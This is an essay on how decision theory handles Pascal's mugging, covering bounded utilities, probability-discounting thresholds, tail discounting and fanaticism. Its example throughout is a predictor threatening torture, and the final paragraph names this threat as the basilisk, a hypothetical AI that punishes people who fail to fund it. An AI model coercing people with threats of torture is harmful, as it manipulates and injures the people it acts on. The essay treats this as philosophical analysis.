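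Limiting how good or bad an outcome can count as being has odd consequences in ethics. When an outcome is already near the limit, making it worse hardly matters. Kosonen compares two coin flips. In the first, heads leads to a large number of miserable lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads leads to far more miserable lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If the misery in the first flip is already near the limit, the extra misery in the second may count for less than the extra lollipop, and the second flip would then be better.

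Gwern objects to an upper limit for similar reasons. An immortal being that had reached the greatest possible value would have no reason to do anything more, not even to eat. The limit is also hard to set. If it is too high, the mugger can still succeed, and if it is too low, the being gives up while there is still good to do.

A person thinking only about their own punishment may accept a limit on how bad an outcome can be more easily than someone thinking about populations. They could plausibly say that the second trillion years of torture would add less badness than the first. But they would then have to accept that, close enough to the limit, they would give up almost nothing to avoid the second trillion years.

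### Treating small probabilities as zero

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century that people should ignore very small probabilities, however much is at stake. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) defends the same rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* and applies it to Pascal's mugging. The rule requires a discount threshold, which is the level below which a person treats a probability as zero.

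Kosonen lists the thresholds proposed by Monton and by two eighteenth-century French writers, Buffon and Condorcet. In 1939, the French mathematician Émile Borel gave several thresholds for different purposes. TalkOrigins, a website about evolution and creationism, explains how he arrived at the first two. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of the foundations of probability theory, gives his threshold for the cosmic scale.

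| Who proposed it | Threshold | Where it comes from | Compared with one in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | 10^20 times larger |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37 | 7 × 10^18 times larger |
| Borel, human scale | 1 in 10^6 | The rate of traffic deaths in Paris | 10^18 times larger |
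| Borel, terrestrial scale | 1 in 10^15 | The human figure divided by a billion, for the world's population | A billion times larger |
| Monton | 1 in 2 × 10^15 | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | 500 million times larger |
| Borel, cosmic scale | 1 in 10^50 | Meant for questions such as whether the laws of physics are wrong | 10^26 times smaller |

One in 10^24 is far below the thresholds at which Buffon, Condorcet and Monton would ignore a probability. Only Borel's cosmic threshold is lower. Borel didn't regard any of these thresholds as a law of mathematics, and Monton thinks the choice is subjective within reason.

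Someone who treats probabilities below a threshold as zero can accept an epistemic floor, a lowest credence that anyone can justify, and still refuse to pay. Suppose a critic is right that nobody can justify a credence below one in 10^20 in the predictor's threat. By Monton's threshold, one in 10^20 counts as zero, so the person should refuse whatever the predictor threatens. To show that the person should pay, the critic would also have to show that people should take probabilities that small into account. If the floor is one in a billion, it is too high for Monton's threshold to rule out the threat, but Borel's human threshold still would.

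The larger thresholds conflict with precautions that sensible people take. Airline pilots practise for an engine failure on take-off, although engine failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Kosonen quotes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that an asteroid or comet has one chance in a million of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, and astronomers still watch for asteroids. People don't regard either precaution as giving in to Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky, who coined that phrase, regrets that people now use it for any appeal with high stakes, because high stakes don't make a probability low. If the questioner in the LessWrong thread is right that responding to the threat changes the chance of something significant by one in 1,000, that is an ordinary large risk, and anyone who wants to dismiss it has to argue that the estimate is wrong. There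 is good reason to distrust the estimate, because it comes from a chain of guesses, whereas the figure for engine failures comes from millions of flights.

### What counts as one possibility?

A threshold is only useful if people know what to apply it to. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the threshold is one in a million and the largest prize is a million dollars, there are 1,000,002 equally likely results. Only one loses money, and the average prize is about half a million dollars. But each result has a probability below the threshold, so someone who applies the threshold to individual results ignores them all and has no reason to play.

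The predictor's threat has the same problem. The probability of "It will torture me" might be above the threshold even if the probability of "It will torture me for exactly 7,204,311 days" is below it, as is the probability for every other exact number of days. Kosonen makes the same point about asteroids. The risk of extinction from an impact this century can be large enough to count even though the risk in each separate hour is not. Crossing a road once without looking may be quite safe, but a person who treats the risk as zero every time will probably be hit eventually.

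It also matters whether the threshold applies to outcomes or to states of the world. Take the person whose risk of punishment is one in a million if they comply and higher by one in 10^24 if they refuse. If Monton's threshold applies to outcomes, punishment is too likely to ignore. It stays in the calculation for both choices, along with the tiny difference in probability, so a large enough punishment would still make complying the better choice. If the threshold applies to states, the person should refuse, because the state in which only refusing leads to punishment has a probability of about one in 10^24 and is ignored.

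Gwern shows how someone could exploit a person who ignores probabilities below a threshold. In his example, a friend ignores all probabilities of one in 20 or less. You offer to roll a 20-sided die, pay him a penny if it lands on anything from 1 to 19, and take everything he owns if it lands on 20. He thinks he can't lose. The same trick works against a smaller threshold if the die has more sides.

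Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that a person following the rule stops caring how likely or how bad an outcome is once its probability falls below the threshold. They would be indifferent between one chance in 10^24 of torture and one in 10^20, and between a day of torture and a century, as long as both probabilities were below the threshold. Some versions of the rule let tiny probabilities break ties, so the person could at least choose the smaller risk when the options are otherwise equal.

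Kosonen prefers tail discounting to the simplest form of discounting. A person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small portion of probability at each end. In Pruss's game this removes only the very lowest and highest prizes, so the game is worth playing. The exact number of days of torture no longer matters either, because all the possible numbers fall together at the bad end and their probabilities add up. But she also finds that discounting in general can lead a person to make a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off, which she regards as a difficult challenge.

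Razdan's engineering preprint *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes building AI agents that combine a threshold, bounded utilities and well-calibrated starting probabilities. Each could help where another is weak, but the designer would still have to choose the numbers and decide what counts as one possibility.

### Accepting the gamble

Some philosophers think the alternatives are bad enough that people should consider letting tiny probabilities of huge harms determine what they do. Kosonen calls this view probability fanaticism. It holds that for any probability above zero, some harm is great enough that a person should accept a sure loss to avoid that chance of it.

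Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a large enough payoff outweighs a tiny probability. Kosonen retells their story of a devil who visits someone with one year left to live. The devil offers to swap that year for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and the person accepts. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability. Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the person has about two chances in 10^22 of living for 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die that night. Another 5,200 or so trades would bring the chance down to one in 10^24.

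Anyone who wants to stop the devil has to refuse a trade that offers ten times as much life for a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they call accepting every trade recklessness. The third option is to say that each deal is better than the last but the final one isn't better than the first, which means giving up the axiom that if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then *A* is better than *C*. Beckstead and Thomas also describe versions with bad outcomes, in which each threat is a little less likely than the one before but much worse.

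Another argument for fanaticism doesn't begin by assuming that people should multiply probabilities by stakes. Kosonen sets it out for happy lives, and the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has used a similar one. It works for threats too. Suppose complying costs a day of pain and refusing carries a 10% chance of 11 days. On a distant planet, a stranger has a 10% chance of suffering no pain and a 9% chance of each number of days from one to ten. Nothing the threatened person does affects the stranger, but it happens that refusing leads to punishment in exactly the case where the stranger suffers nothing. The total pain for the two of them is then:

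| Total days of pain | Probability after complying | Probability after refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The only difference is that refusing replaces a 1% chance of one day with a 1% chance of 11 days, so refusing is worse. If the stranger's pain is the same whatever the person does, it seems irrelevant to the decision, so refusing must be worse without the stranger too. The same construction works when the chance of punishment is one in 10^24, provided the punishment lasts slightly more than 10^24 days, which is the same limit the homeowner's rule gives.

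To resist this, a person has to say that pain on a distant planet can affect what they should do here even though they can't change it. That sounds absurd, but Kosonen reports a problem with the opposite principle. For gambles with infinitely many possible results, it conflicts with the rule that a gamble is better if it offers better results with the same probabilities. Someone who gives up the principle for infinite gambles needs a reason to keep it for finite ones.

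The fanatic can also lose money for certain. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three and so on. Every possible prize is finite, but the average is infinite, so a fanatic prefers an unused ticket to any prize it could produce. Suppose she has a ticket for a slightly better game, with one extra life added to each prize. Whatever she wins, she would pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to the ordinary game. She predicts this and doesn't want to end up with a worse ticket and $100 less, so she pays $50 now to prevent the offer. She could have kept her ticket for free by refusing every offer.

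Other consequences are hard to believe. In Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation*, a donor can either fund an anti-malaria charity, which is certain to save 1,000 happy lives, or fund research on a mythical substance, which has one chance in 10^18 of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, a million times that of the charity. In Kosonen's case, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every 50 years. Each time the coin lands tails, everyone on Earth is in excruciating pain for the next 50 years. The chance of a single head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex, but the prize is a thousand googolplex happy planets. Pascal accepts, and humanity suffers for a billion years.

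Wilkinson finds a further problem in *The unexpected value of the future* for people who rank options by expected value and count all lives equally. If they include everything that might happen in the distant future, they can't compare any option they actually have with any other, or even with an identical one. He calls this apparently absurd and considers whether a risk-sensitive theory could avoid it.

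A fanatic may not obey the predictor anyway. She has to weigh the expected harm from the threat that frightens her against every other remote possibility her choice could affect, including rival AIs that would punish her for complying and universes with a googolplex people in them. Next to those, 114 trillion years of torture for one person is negligible. Someone who gives money to an AI project because the basilisk frightened them has responded to one threat without considering the other possibilities.
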